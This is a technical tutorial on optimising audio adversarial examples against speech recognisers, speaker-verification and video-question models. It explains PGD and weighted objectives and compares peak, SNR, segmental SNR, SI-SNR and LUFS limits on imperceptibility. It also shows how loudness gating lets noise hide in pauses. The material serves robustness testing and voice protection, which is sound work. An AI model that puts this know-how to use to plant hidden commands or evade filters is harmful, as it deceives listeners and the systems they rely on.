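# Perceptual penalties, SNR floors and loudness limits in the optimisation of inaudible audio adversarial examples

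## How an audio adversarial example is optimised

An audio adversarial example is a recording altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model produces the wrong output while listeners notice nothing unusual. The model may be a speech recogniser that turns speech into text, a speaker-verification system that checks whether a voice belongs to the person who claims it, or a synthesiser that clones a voice from a sample. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, set the pattern for much of the later work. They altered recordings from a public speech collection so that DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, transcribed each one as a phrase they had picked at random. They tried a thousand pairs of recording and phrase and succeeded with all of them.

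An optimisation program finds the alteration by changing the recording slightly, measuring the result, and repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. It needs one number for how close the model is to producing the desired output and another for how much of the alteration a listener would hear. The first can be calculated from the model's output. Researchers have tried many formulas for the second, but none is universally accepted.

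### The recording, the model and the gradient

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. DeepSpeech takes 16,000 samples per second, as whole numbers between −32,768 and 32,767; other software rescales this range to between −1 and 1. A sample's amplitude is its distance from zero. The recording, x, and the perturbation, δ, are lists of the same length, and the model receives their sum, x + δ.

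Engineers compare amplitudes in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for ratios. An amplitude r times as large as another is 20 log₁₀ r dB above it, so a signal with a tenth of another's amplitude is at −20 dB relative to it, and one with a thousandth is at −60 dB. A decibel figure for a perturbation means little without its reference, which might be the recording's largest sample or its total energy.

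A single sample contains almost no information about pitch or vowels, so software cuts the recording into short frames (DeepSpeech uses 50 per second) and computes the energy at each frequency in each frame. The resulting grid of time against frequency is called the short-time spectrum. Speech recognisers and mathematical models of hearing commonly work from some version of it.

A model's loss is a number that grows as its output gets further from a given answer. DeepSpeech produces, for every frame, a probability for each letter, for the space and for a blank symbol. Many frame-by-frame sequences collapse to the same phrase once one merges repeated letters and drops the blanks. Its loss, known as CTC loss, adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that collapse to a phrase t and takes the negative logarithm:

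$$\ell(x,t) = -\log p(t \mid x)$$

The loss is lower when the model assigns t a higher probability. Its gradient with respect to the recording is a list of slopes, one per audio sample, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that sample's value increased slightly. Training uses slopes with respect to the model's parameters, but someone making an adversarial example keeps those parameters fixed and uses the slopes for the recording.

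That calculation runs backwards through every layer of the model, so it requires access to the model's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system. It says the main reason to study such a strong assumption is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. The methods below all assume white-box access.

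### Who makes them, and to what end

Attackers make audio adversarial examples, typically to hide a command for a voice assistant in an advertisement. Robustness testers use the same mathematics to find out how badly a model can fail, and people who publish recordings of their own voices use it to protect against voice cloning. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) perturbs each utterance before publication so that a speaker-verification system will reject any speech cloned from it. The published recording must stay unobtrusive, intelligible and usable. These roles can overlap. *RVCBench* (2026) tests voice-cloning models against several such protections, and also tries a speech denoiser that an impostor might use to remove them.

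The attack loss is the part of the objective that falls as the output approaches the attacker's goal, so it differs between targeted and untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the output must be a particular phrase t, and the attack loss is ℓ(x + δ, t). In an untargeted attack, any error counts, so the attack loss is the negated loss on the correct transcript y, −ℓ(x + δ, y), and lowering it drives the model's output away from y. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted errors were of little interest to an attacker, who gains nothing when "sentence" is transcribed as "sentense". They are more useful to a tester, who wants to measure the total damage.

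### Three forms of the problem

Suppose a toy recogniser takes a clip of two samples, x = (0.5, −0.2), and computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 0.3. It outputs "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. This clip scores 1, so the output is "yes", and the goal is to change it to "no". The score itself can serve as the attack loss. A distortion measure is any number that represents how different the altered clip x + δ is from x. This example uses the ordinary length of δ, written ‖δ‖₂.

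The *budget form* fixes a hard upper limit ε on the distortion measure D and asks for the lowest attack loss L within it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x,\,x+\delta) \le \epsilon$$

In the toy case, the best direction is directly opposite the slopes (3, 4), and each unit of length in that direction lowers the score by 5. A budget of 0.1 lowers the score to 0.5, which is still "yes", while a budget of 0.3 lowers it to −0.5, which is "no".

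The *weighted form* drops the hard limit and charges for distortion instead:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta) + \lambda\, P(x,\,x+\delta)$$

Here P is a penalty that grows with the change, and λ is the trade-off weight. P is called a perceptual penalty if it comes from a model of hearing. If P is half the squared length of δ, the toy problem has the exact solution δ = −(3, 4)/λ. A weight of 25 gives δ = (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2 and brings the score to exactly 0. With a weight of 50, the answer stays "yes". A weight of 10 flips the answer, but δ then has length 0.5, two and a half times the necessary distortion.

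The *minimum-distortion form* asks for the smallest change that works at all:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D(x,\,x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{the model's output on } x+\delta \text{ being } t$$

For the toy clip the answer is again (−0.12, −0.16), so a budget of 0.2, a weight of 25 and the minimum-distortion form all give the same perturbation. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack* from a Purdue University course, presents the three forms as equivalent in this sense once their constants are tuned, and works through the linear case. Real recognisers are not linear, and with a curved loss some budgets can reach compromises between attack and distortion that no weight reaches. A gradient method may also stop at a local optimum in any of the three forms.

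Testers tend to prefer the budget form because it lets them compare models or disturbances at a fixed level of distortion. In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, for example, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) scale the finished perturbation up to use the whole budget, so that it has the same energy as the ordinary noise they compare it with. However, the budget form does not reward a perturbation for being quieter than the limit. The weighted form rewards every reduction in distortion but guarantees no particular level of it. Huang and Toda (2026) report in *Attacking UTMOS* that penalised attacks achieved higher success rates and lower distortion than the earlier hard-limit attacks.

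The minimum-distortion form looks closest to what an attacker is after, and Carlini and Wagner began from it. The trouble is the constraint. A transcript either matches the target or does not, and a yes-or-no condition has no useful slope. They therefore moved to a weighted sum, and found that with a distortion measure based on the largest single sample the optimiser tended to oscillate without settling. Their eventual procedure combines all three forms:

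$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x+\delta,t) \quad \text{subject to a peak limit } \tau$$

They solved this with a large τ, then repeatedly lowered τ and resumed from the previous solution until they could no longer find one. Their constant c multiplies the attack loss, so a large c has the same effect as a small λ in the formula above. Weights from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking which convention each paper follows.

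The attack loss affects how much distortion the result contains. CTC loss keeps falling as letters that are already right become more certain, so the optimiser keeps adding distortion to make them more certain. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss that stops falling for a letter once that letter scores higher than the alternatives. This reduced the average perturbation from −31 dB to −38 dB relative to the recording's peak. However, the quieter examples were reliable only when the recogniser picked the most likely symbol in each frame, and a more thorough search often failed to produce the exact phrase.

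Mixed objectives remain common. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) formulates the Carlini–Wagner attack as a weighted sum under a peak limit. *DUAP* (2026), which attacks speech and speaker recognition together, minimises the sum of its attack losses and a penalty based on a model of hearing, also under a peak limit.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard method for the budget form is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes as the stronger, many-step version of an older one-step attack.

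1. Start with δ at zero, or at small random values inside the budget.
2. Feed x + δ to the model, and compute the attack loss and its gradient with respect to δ.
3. Move δ a short step against the gradient, so that the attack loss falls.
4. If δ now breaks the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that respects it. This is the projection.
5. Clip x + δ to the range that a sound file can hold, and return to the second step.

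The projection is easy for simple budgets. If the budget limits the largest sample magnitude, one clips each sample of δ to between −ε and ε. If it limits the L2 norm, and therefore the energy, one multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε.

With a length budget of 0.2 and steps of length 0.15, the first step on the toy clip gives δ = (−0.09, −0.12) and a score of 0.25. The second step takes δ to (−0.18, −0.24), which has length 0.3, so the projection shrinks it by a third to (−0.12, −0.16). The score is now 0 and the answer is "no". Any further step would be projected back to the same point.

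With a peak limit, most implementations use only the sign of each slope and move every sample by the same amount. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, derives the reason for a linear model, where the best perturbation under a per-sample limit changes every sample by the maximum allowed. This includes samples in the pauses between words, which affects how audible the perturbation is.

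Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, ran this version for 100 steps on a thousand utterances and compared it with random noise under the same peak limit. At ε = 0.001, which is 60 dB below the recording's peak, PGD raised the word error rate (the share of words transcribed wrongly) of the recogniser Whisper from 5.25% on clean speech to 38.46%, while random noise left it at 5.21%. The shared limit kept the two disturbances similar in size, so the extra errors came from the direction of PGD's perturbation.

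### What "imperceptible" can mean

Papers use the word for at least three goals. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) separated them in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* by asking what a person in the situation would have to be fooled about.

The strictest goal is that the change be *inaudible*, meaning that someone who hears x and x + δ side by side cannot tell them apart. The difference from the original is the right thing to measure only for this goal. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, list the size of δ, the signal-to-noise ratio and listening tests as separate measures of this difference, and regard listening tests as the most direct.

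A sound can also be *audible but unsuspicious*. Someone who overhears a television advertisement has no original to compare it with, so the advertisement only has to avoid sounding odd. Gilmer and colleagues place the voice-assistant attack in this category, and point out that even this scenario requires a person in earshot and an assistant that gives no spoken confirmation. *SceneGuard* (2025) applies the idea to voice protection by adding clearly audible background noise that fits the scene, on the argument that inaudible perturbations are too easy to remove. This method would score poorly on a measure of distance from x, though the noise may not bother listeners.

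The loosest goal is to keep the *speech intelligible*. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirated boxing match. The stream must evade an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. *FreeTalk* (2025) prioritises intelligibility in its voice protection, though it also tries to keep the speech natural. In *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021), the mildest of four masks raised DeepSpeech's word error rate from 0.13 to 0.35, while the rate for human listeners rose only from 0.07 to 0.10. The strongest mask also made the speech hard for people to understand, raising their error rate to 0.77.

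A recording can pass one of these tests and fail another. At their largest peak limit, 0.02, Prescott and colleagues raised Whisper's word error rate to 95.52%. STOI, an intelligibility score that is 1 for an untouched recording, stayed at 0.932. PESQ, which predicts how listeners would rate speech quality, fell from 4.64 to 1.59. By these scores, the speech probably remained intelligible but sounded much worse. A protector who promised only intelligible speech might accept the file, but one who promised an inaudible change could not.

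### Why a small number need not be a small sound

Sample-by-sample measures came to audio from work on images, where two pictures look the same if their pixel values differ little enough. Huang and Toda warn that the same does not hold for speech quality, because noise that barely changes the waveform can strongly change the perceived quality.

Equally large perturbations can differ in audibility, partly because hearing depends on frequency. A loud sound hides quieter ones at certain other frequencies (auditory masking), and the ear cannot hear sounds below a certain level. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, note that early attacks measured distortion on the raw samples and so ignored masking. A perturbation with the same energy, and therefore the same ‖δ‖₂, may be inaudible under a loud vowel but audible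 as hiss in the pause after it. In Prescott and colleagues' random-noise control, noise with a peak limit of 0.005, or 46 dB below the recording's peak, lowered PESQ from 4.64 to 2.97.

A large perturbation can also be inaudible. Reversing the sign of every sample in a recording x usually makes no audible difference when the recording is played through a single loudspeaker, yet the perturbation is δ = −2x, which is 6 dB stronger than the recording.

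## Limits on peak and energy: the decibel measure and the SNR floor

The simplest distortion measures express the ratio of the perturbation's size to the recording's size in decibels. One common version compares the largest samples and another compares the energies. Neither models hearing. Researchers use them because they take almost no computation and make the projection step trivial.

### Comparing the peaks

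Carlini and Wagner's measure from 2018 takes the level of a signal to be the level of its largest sample, and subtracts the recording's level from the perturbation's:

$$\mathrm{dB}(x) = \max_i\, 20\log_{10}|x_i|, \qquad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = \mathrm{dB}(\delta) - \mathrm{dB}(x)$$

The result is normally negative, and a more negative number means a smaller perturbation. At −38 dB, the average they reached with their improved loss, the largest sample of δ is about one eightieth of the largest sample of x. They called this quantity relative loudness, although it includes no frequency weighting or other adjustment for perceived loudness.

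Limiting this measure is the same as setting a peak limit. If δ must stay at least 40 dB below a recording whose largest sample is 1, then no sample of δ may exceed 0.01.

The measure depends on one sample of δ and one sample of x, so perturbations with the same value can differ greatly in energy. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) looked for universal perturbations, single signals that cause errors when added to almost any recording. In their targeted attacks on five classifiers of environmental sound, one of their methods clipped every sample of the perturbation to at most 0.12. For four of the five classifiers, the average peak measure was −18.4 dB, which is 20 log₁₀ 0.12, but the perturbations differed in energy, with average signal-to-noise ratios from 22.7 to 26.2 dB.

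### Comparing the energies

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) uses every sample:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(x,\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Here a higher number means a smaller perturbation. Using the root mean square (RMS) of each signal, the square root of its average squared sample, gives the same result because x and δ have the same length, so the length cancels.

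The same SNR gives different percentages in the energy and amplitude forms of the equation, which is a common source of confusion. *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019), an attack on speech recognisers and sound classifiers, describes an average SNR of 18.72 dB as less than 2% distortion. That is correct for energy, where the ratio is 1.3%, but the perturbation's amplitude is 11.6% of the recording's.

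SNR and the peak measure can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. Suppose a 10-second speech clip at 16,000 samples per second has a largest sample of 1 and an RMS of 0.1. A perturbation that changes every sample by plus or minus 0.01, as attacks that use only the signs of the gradient tend to do, is a steady hiss. Its peak measure is −40 dB and its SNR is 20 dB. A perturbation that changes only one sample, by 0.1, is a click. Its peak measure is −20 dB, which is 20 dB worse, but its SNR is 52 dB, which is 32 dB better.

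The gap comes from the crest factor, which is the ratio of a signal's peak to its RMS. With crest factors in decibels,

$$\mathrm{SNR}(x,\delta) = -\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) + \mathrm{crest}(\delta) - \mathrm{crest}(x)$$

The speech clip has a crest factor of 20 dB and the hiss has one of 0 dB, so the gap between their levels is 20 dB smaller when measured by SNR than by peaks. Reporting only the peak measure for a sign-based attack therefore makes the perturbation look much smaller than its SNR would.

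The two measures also disagree in real results. Abdoli and colleagues attacked one classifier with two methods, a greedy one and one that penalises the perturbation's level. The greedy method produced an average SNR of 22.9 dB and a peak measure of −14.0 dB, while the penalty method produced 20.6 dB and −18.1 dB. The greedy perturbation is therefore smaller by SNR but larger by peak, and we can't tell from either measure which perturbation a listener would notice first.

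### From a floor to a radius

An SNR floor is a minimum value s that the SNR must reach. Rearranging the definition turns it into a budget on the length of δ:

$$20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2} \ge s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon = \|x\|_2\,10^{-s/20}$$

So the permitted perturbations fill a ball of radius ε around the recording. Raising the SNR floor by 20 dB divides the radius by ten, and a 6 dB rise roughly halves it.

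For the 10-second clip, with 160,000 samples and an RMS of 0.1, ‖x‖₂ is 40. A floor of 30 dB gives a radius of about 1.26, or a perturbation RMS of 0.0032. The RMS is more useful because the radius also grows with the length of the clip. The allowed perturbation also scales with the recording's level, so saving the same speech at a tenth of the amplitude reduces it to a tenth. A fixed peak limit, by contrast, allows the same perturbation in a whispered recording as in a shouted one unless the tester adjusts it.

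There are two ways to make a perturbation meet the floor, and papers do not always separate them. *Capping* shrinks δ only if it is too long. *Rescaling* sets its length to exactly ε whether it was too long or too short:

$$\text{cap: } \delta \leftarrow \delta\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{rescale: } \delta \leftarrow \epsilon\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

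The ordinary projection caps the perturbation's energy, which enforces a minimum SNR. Rescaling the perturbation to exactly that energy limit instead fixes the SNR, which suits experiments that compare different perturbations at equal energy.

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues use both a cap and rescaling. They rescale recorded babble and competing speech to SNRs of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. Their adversarial attack caps the perturbation after each of 300 steps and rescales it once at the end. They only cap the Gaussian noise, which starts with an RMS of 0.01. Against speech with an RMS of 0.1, this noise is already at 20 dB, so SNR floors of 0, 10 and 20 dB would all leave it unchanged. In the nominal 0 dB condition, the babble would have ten times the amplitude of the Gaussian noise, and comparing their effects would partly measure this difference in amplitude.

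After rescaling, they clip x + δ to the range a sound file can hold. Clipping can raise the SNR but cannot push it below the floor, because the original recording already lies within that range and any sample that is clipped moves closer to the original.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, write their SNR constraint as a floor but meet it by rescaling each perturbation to exactly 20 dB. They simulate an attack on live speech. A neural network receives the start of an utterance and a language model's prediction of the next words, then produces three seconds of perturbation for speech it has not yet received. During training they rescale the perturbation before computing the attack loss, which fixes its energy, so the network learns only its shape. The strongest configuration raised the recogniser's word error rate from 2.05% to 35.63%.

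The rescaling step depends on the energy of the speech being perturbed. This can be measured from a stored test recording, but an attacker perturbing live speech would have to guess how loudly the person was about to speak. A wrong guess would overshoot or undershoot the 20 dB target.

### Penalising the level instead

An optimiser can also charge for the perturbation's level without fixing a maximum. Abdoli and colleagues' penalty method does this for a universal perturbation. Apart from a change of variables that keeps the altered samples in range, it minimises

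$$20\log_{10}\mathrm{RMS}(\delta) + c\cdot G(x+\delta)$$

where G is an attack loss that stops falling once the wrong answer leads by a chosen margin. The constant c multiplies the attack loss, as in Carlini and Wagner's formula.

Abdoli and colleagues call the first term the sound pressure level. Strictly, sound pressure level compares the pressure in the air with a fixed physical reference, so it depends on the playback volume. A penalty computed from a file can only use the level of the digital samples.

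Because the penalty is logarithmic, halving the perturbation always lowers the penalty by 6 dB, however small the perturbation already is. Its slope has size 8.7/‖δ‖₂, so it pushes δ towards zero more strongly as δ shrinks, whereas the slope of a squared-length penalty would shrink to zero. The level of a zero perturbation is minus infinity while G stays finite, so minimising the formula exactly would give a useless silent perturbation for any value of c. The method works because the program stops as soon as it has fooled about nine tenths of the training recordings, or after 100 rounds.

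In the untargeted attacks, the penalty method fooled the five classifiers on 83% to 92% of test recordings, compared with 41% to 89% for the greedy method. Part of that gain came from adding perturbations with more energy, since the penalty method had the lower average SNR for four of the five classifiers.

An average SNR is a weak guarantee for a universal perturbation, because the perturbation's energy is fixed while the recordings' energy varies. A perturbation with an RMS of 0.01 has an SNR of 20 dB against speech with an RMS of 0.1, but 0 dB against a recording with an RMS of 0.01. To guarantee an SNR floor, the program would have to scale the perturbation separately for each recording.

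### One number for the whole clip

SNR adds up energy over the entire recording, so an optimiser can concentrate the perturbation in any part of it. Suppose the speech in the 10-second clip with the 30 dB floor has an even level. If the optimiser puts all the permitted energy into 0.1 seconds, the perturbation's average power there is a hundred times that over the whole clip. Its RMS in that stretch is 0.032 and the local SNR is 10 dB, but the clip as a whole still satisfies the floor. If the burst falls in a pause where the background has an RMS of 0.001, the local SNR is −30 dB.

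An SNR figure is incomplete without the length of audio over which it was computed. Xie and colleagues compute theirs over the three seconds that they perturb. In a 12-second utterance of even level, their 20 dB would become 26 dB if they counted the whole utterance. If a paper applied a 20 dB floor to the whole utterance, a similar three-second perturbation could have an SNR of only 14 dB over those three seconds.

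Du and colleagues used a voice-activity detector to confine the perturbation to speech and keep it out of the pauses. This raised the average SNR from 18.72 to 20.01 dB on one speech collection and from 16.54 to 18.34 dB on another. Gains of this size are expected, because the inactive parts take up nearly a third of an example clip that they plot, and removing a steady noise from a third of a clip raises the SNR by 1.8 dB. Listeners may well notice the change more than that number suggests, because noise is easiest to hear where nothing covers it, which SNR does not take into account.

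Segmental SNR is the usual attempt to repair the problem. It divides the recording into M short frames, computes the SNR of each in decibels, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{seg}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i\in k} x_i^2}{\sum_{i\in k}\delta_i^2}$$

An untouched frame has an infinite SNR, so implementations usually restrict each frame's value to a range such as −10 to 35 dB.

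Averaging in decibels makes a large difference for steady noise. Suppose half the clip is speech with an RMS of 0.141 and half is pauses with an RMS of 0.001, so that the overall RMS is 0.1. Steady noise at the 30 dB floor has an SNR of 33 dB in the speech and −10 dB in the pauses. The segmental SNR is therefore 11.5 dB, which is low enough to suggest a problem.

Averaging the SNR over frames does not reveal the burst in the evenly spoken clip. One per cent of the frames have an SNR of 10 dB and the rest sit at the 35 dB ceiling, so the average is 34.75 dB, which is higher than the ordinary SNR of 30 dB. To rule out bursts, the floor must apply to every frame separately. The projection is still easy, because the program shrinks δ frame by frame, but the limit is so strict that a frame of digital silence permits no perturbation. Masking thresholds, which a later section covers, set a separate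 limit for each frequency band in each frame.

### Is 20 dB inaudible?

Several papers treat an SNR of 20 dB as the point where a perturbation becomes inaudible. Du and colleagues attribute the figure to the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), the record companies' trade body, according to which imperceptible noise "requires at least 20 dB". They cite no IFPI document, but for the SNR measure itself they cite a book on audio watermarking, the practice of hiding an identifying signal in a recording, so the threshold may have come from there. A requirement for watermarks in commercial music would not obviously apply to speech full of pauses.

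The 20 dB claim changed as other papers repeated it. Du and colleagues present an SNR of 20 dB as necessary for noise to be imperceptible. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, cite them for the converse, that noise is imperceptible whenever the SNR is 20 dB or more. Abdoli and colleagues say more loosely that SNRs above 20 dB are acceptable.

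A change can be inaudible at an SNR well below 20 dB. For example, inverting a recording's polarity (δ = −2x) usually goes unheard, although the SNR is −6 dB. In practice, however, the listening evidence in these papers suggests that 20 dB is often not enough to make a perturbation inaudible.

Du and colleagues recruited 200 native English speakers online. Each heard 20 ordinary one-word commands and 20 adversarial ones made to attack a small speech-command recogniser. Listeners identified the adversarial commands almost as often as the ordinary ones (92.0% against 93.5%), but 38.5% of participants found the adversarial clips "a little noisy" and a further 10.5% found them "noisy". Adversarial commands against that recogniser had an average SNR of 22.36 dB, which is above the supposed threshold.

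The paper gives no matching noisiness figures for the ordinary commands, and some of those recordings may already have sounded noisy. Few participants thought the noise came from the sample itself. Of all participants, 4.5% chose "a little noisy" and attributed the noise to the sample, and 2.5% chose "noisy" and did the same. Du and colleagues conclude that the attack is stealthy. Their result supports the claim that listeners were not suspicious, which is weaker than the claim that they heard nothing.

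Koerich and colleagues ran the more direct, though very small, comparison. They attacked a music-genre classifier that works on spectrograms, which are images of a recording's short-time spectrum, and then turned the altered spectrograms back into sound. The resulting audio also fooled a classifier that works on waveforms, whose accuracy fell from 78% to 28% with a one-step attack. The average SNR was 14.6 dB for that attack and 20.2 dB for a many-step version.

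Four listeners heard pairs of original and adversarial clips through desktop speakers. On average they noticed a difference in every pair, which most of them described as a "small background noise". Koerich and colleagues call these results disappointing. The SNRs had a standard deviation of about 6 dB, which means many clips must have been below 20 dB. Because the paper does not break the answers down by SNR, the test cannot locate a threshold, but it is evidence against assuming that nobody will notice the noise when the average SNR is 20 dB.

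If speech has an RMS of 0.1, steady noise 20 dB below it has an RMS of 0.01. During a pause where the background has an RMS of 0.001, that noise has ten times the amplitude of the background.

In the same study, Koerich and colleagues also rebuilt sound from a coarser kind of spectrogram that loses information about the waveform. Even without an attack, the rebuilt sound had an SNR of only 8.7 dB relative to the original. When they used this rebuilt sound as the reference for the attacked versions, the SNRs were 42.7 and 44.2 dB. They rightly call these figures misleading, because the reference already contained the damage from rebuilding.

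### Scale-invariant SNR and the SoundBreak attacks

A change of volume counts as distortion in ordinary SNR: if someone doubles every sample, δ equals x and the SNR is 0 dB. Scale-invariant SNR (SI-SNR) ignores such changes. After subtracting the mean from both signals, it splits the altered recording into a scaled copy of the original and a remainder e:

$$x+\delta = a\,x + e, \qquad a = \frac{\langle x+\delta,\,x\rangle}{\|x\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{SI-SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\|a\,x\|_2^2}{\|e\|_2^2}$$

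The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching samples. Inverting the polarity gives a = −1 and no remainder, so the SI-SNR is infinite, which is consistent with a listener hearing no difference. Doubling the volume also gives an infinite SI-SNR, although a listener would easily notice the change.

SI-SNR can still give a very poor score to a harmless change. Delaying a pure 1,000 Hz tone by a quarter of a cycle, which is four samples at 16,000 samples per second, makes it uncorrelated with the original. The constant a is then zero and the SI-SNR is minus infinity, yet the tone sounds the same. For added noise unrelated to the recording, a is close to 1 and SI-SNR is nearly the same as ordinary SNR.

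In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use SI-SNR to argue that attacks can succeed with little audible change. They attacked models that answer questions about videos using both the picture and the soundtrack, and altered only the soundtrack. In their abstract, they count an SI-SNR above 0 and an LPIPS of at most 0.08 together as low perceptual distortion. LPIPS is a learned measure of image similarity, which they applied to spectrograms.

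An SI-SNR threshold of 0 dB is very lenient because, as their appendix explains, the noise then has as much energy as the signal. The table gives their results for seven attack losses against the model VideoLLaMA2, with success measured on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about videos. The last column converts the average SI-SNR into an energy ratio.

| Target of the attack loss | Success | SI-SNR | Noise energy ÷ signal energy |
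|---|---|---|---|
| All of the targets below, combined | 96.0% | −6.23 dB | 4.2 |
| Output of the audio encoder | 89.1% | −1.77 dB | 1.5 |
| Attention to sound | 56.2% | 0.33 dB | 0.93 |
| Attention to the picture | 18.7% | −1.02 dB | 1.3 |
| Randomised attention | 17.2% | 0.05 dB | 0.99 |
| Internal states of the model | 15.1% | 0.56 dB | 0.88 |
| Probability of the right answer | 10.3% | −11.48 dB | 14 |

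The two most successful attacks do not reach an SNR of 0 dB, so they fail even this criterion. The best attack that passes it succeeds 56% of the time, and its noise has almost as much energy as the soundtrack. That noise would have to be about 20 dB lower to reach the conventional threshold, which itself allows too much noise.

The low SI-SNR in Hussain and colleagues' study probably does reflect an audible change, although the delayed tone shows that this is not always the case. They added the same ten-second perturbation to every soundtrack, repeating it for longer ones, and normally started the optimisation from a recording of ringing bells. Their peak limits ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 is the largest sample value that a file can hold. Adding an unrelated sound with about as much energy as the original is not a subtle alteration. The low LPIPS values are weak evidence to the contrary,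 because LPIPS was developed for images and the study included no human ratings to check it against.

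## Limits on loudness change in LUFS

SNR counts energy at every frequency equally, although people hear a low rumble far less well than a hiss of the same energy. Broadcasters keep programmes at a similar volume by measuring loudness in LUFS (loudness units relative to full scale), which adjusts for this difference. A difference of one loudness unit (LU) corresponds to one decibel, so turning a whole recording up by 3 dB raises its loudness by 3 LU.

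The definition comes from *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023), a standard from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, known to engineers as BS.1770. The standard uses the unit name LKFS, which is another name for LUFS. ITU (2026) lists a preliminary draft revision from August 2026 among its working papers, but the 2023 version remains in force.

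An optimiser can use LUFS to limit a perturbation. No published study appears to have tested with listeners whether such a limit keeps an adversarial perturbation inaudible, so the arguments for and against it rest on the LUFS standard and on arithmetic. Papers on audio attacks can also use LUFS for other purposes. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated music, adjusts some tracks to −14 LUFS to imitate streaming platforms, but bounds its adversarial noise with a peak limit.

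### How BS.1770 computes loudness

The program first passes each channel through the two K-weighting filters. A shelving filter imitates the acoustic effect of the listener's head, modelled as a rigid sphere. It raises high frequencies by about 4 dB, with the rise centred near 1,700 Hz. A high-pass filter then reduces very low frequencies, by about 1 dB at 100 Hz and 13 dB at 20 Hz. The standard lists the filter coefficients for audio with 48,000 samples per second. Speech at 16,000 samples per second needs different coefficients, because the listed ones would apply the boost and the cut at a third of the proper frequencies.

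The program then divides the filtered audio into 400 ms blocks that overlap by 75%, so a new block starts every 100 ms. For block j of channel i, it averages the squared filtered samples to get the energy z_ij, and computes the loudness of the block:

$$l_j = -0.691 + 10\log_{10}\sum_i G_i\,z_{ij}$$

The channel weight G_i is 1 for the left, right and centre channels and 1.41 for the surround channels. The measurement excludes the low-frequency effects channel. A mono speech recording has one channel, with a weight of 1. The constant −0.691 cancels the gain that K-weighting applies at 997 Hz.

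Two gates then remove the quiet blocks. The absolute gate keeps only blocks above −70 LUFS. The program averages the energy of these blocks, converts the average to a loudness, and sets the relative gate 10 LU below it. If J is the set of blocks above both gates, the final loudness is

$$L = -0.691 + 10\log_{10}\sum_i G_i\left(\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J} z_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose a 10-second clip has five seconds of speech with an RMS of 0.141, followed by a five-second pause whose background has an RMS of 0.001. This example ignores K-weighting and the few blocks that straddle the join. The speech blocks have a loudness of −17.7 LUFS and the pause blocks −60.7 LUFS, so all pass the absolute gate. Their average energy corresponds to −20.7 LUFS, which puts the relative gate at −30.7 LUFS. The pause blocks fall below this gate and are excluded, so the clip's loudness is that of the speech alone,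 −17.7 LUFS.

The blocks also give samples near the edges of a clip less weight. A sample in the middle belongs to four blocks, while one in the first 100 ms belongs to only one, so it has a quarter of the influence. The program discards any incomplete block at the end, so a perturbation in the last few hundredths of a second may not count. A clip shorter than 400 ms has no loudness under this definition.

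### Where gradients pass and where gating breaks them

Every step of the loudness calculation except the gating suits gradient descent. The filters are linear, and the squares, averages and logarithm are differentiable as long as some energy remains. Once the set J is fixed, an optimiser can calculate how each sample affects the loudness.

The set J depends on the audio, but a small change to a sample usually leaves it unchanged and only occasionally adds or removes a whole block. Automatic differentiation therefore treats J as constant. The resulting gradient is zero for samples that belong only to excluded blocks, and it does not indicate when a block is about to cross a gate.

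In the example clip, an optimiser can add noise with an RMS of 0.032 to the pause without changing the measured loudness. That noise is 30 dB above the background, and the SNR over the whole clip is only about 13 dB. At an RMS of 0.033, the pause blocks pass the relative gate and enter the average. The measured loudness then falls by 2.8 LU, because these blocks are much quieter than the speech.

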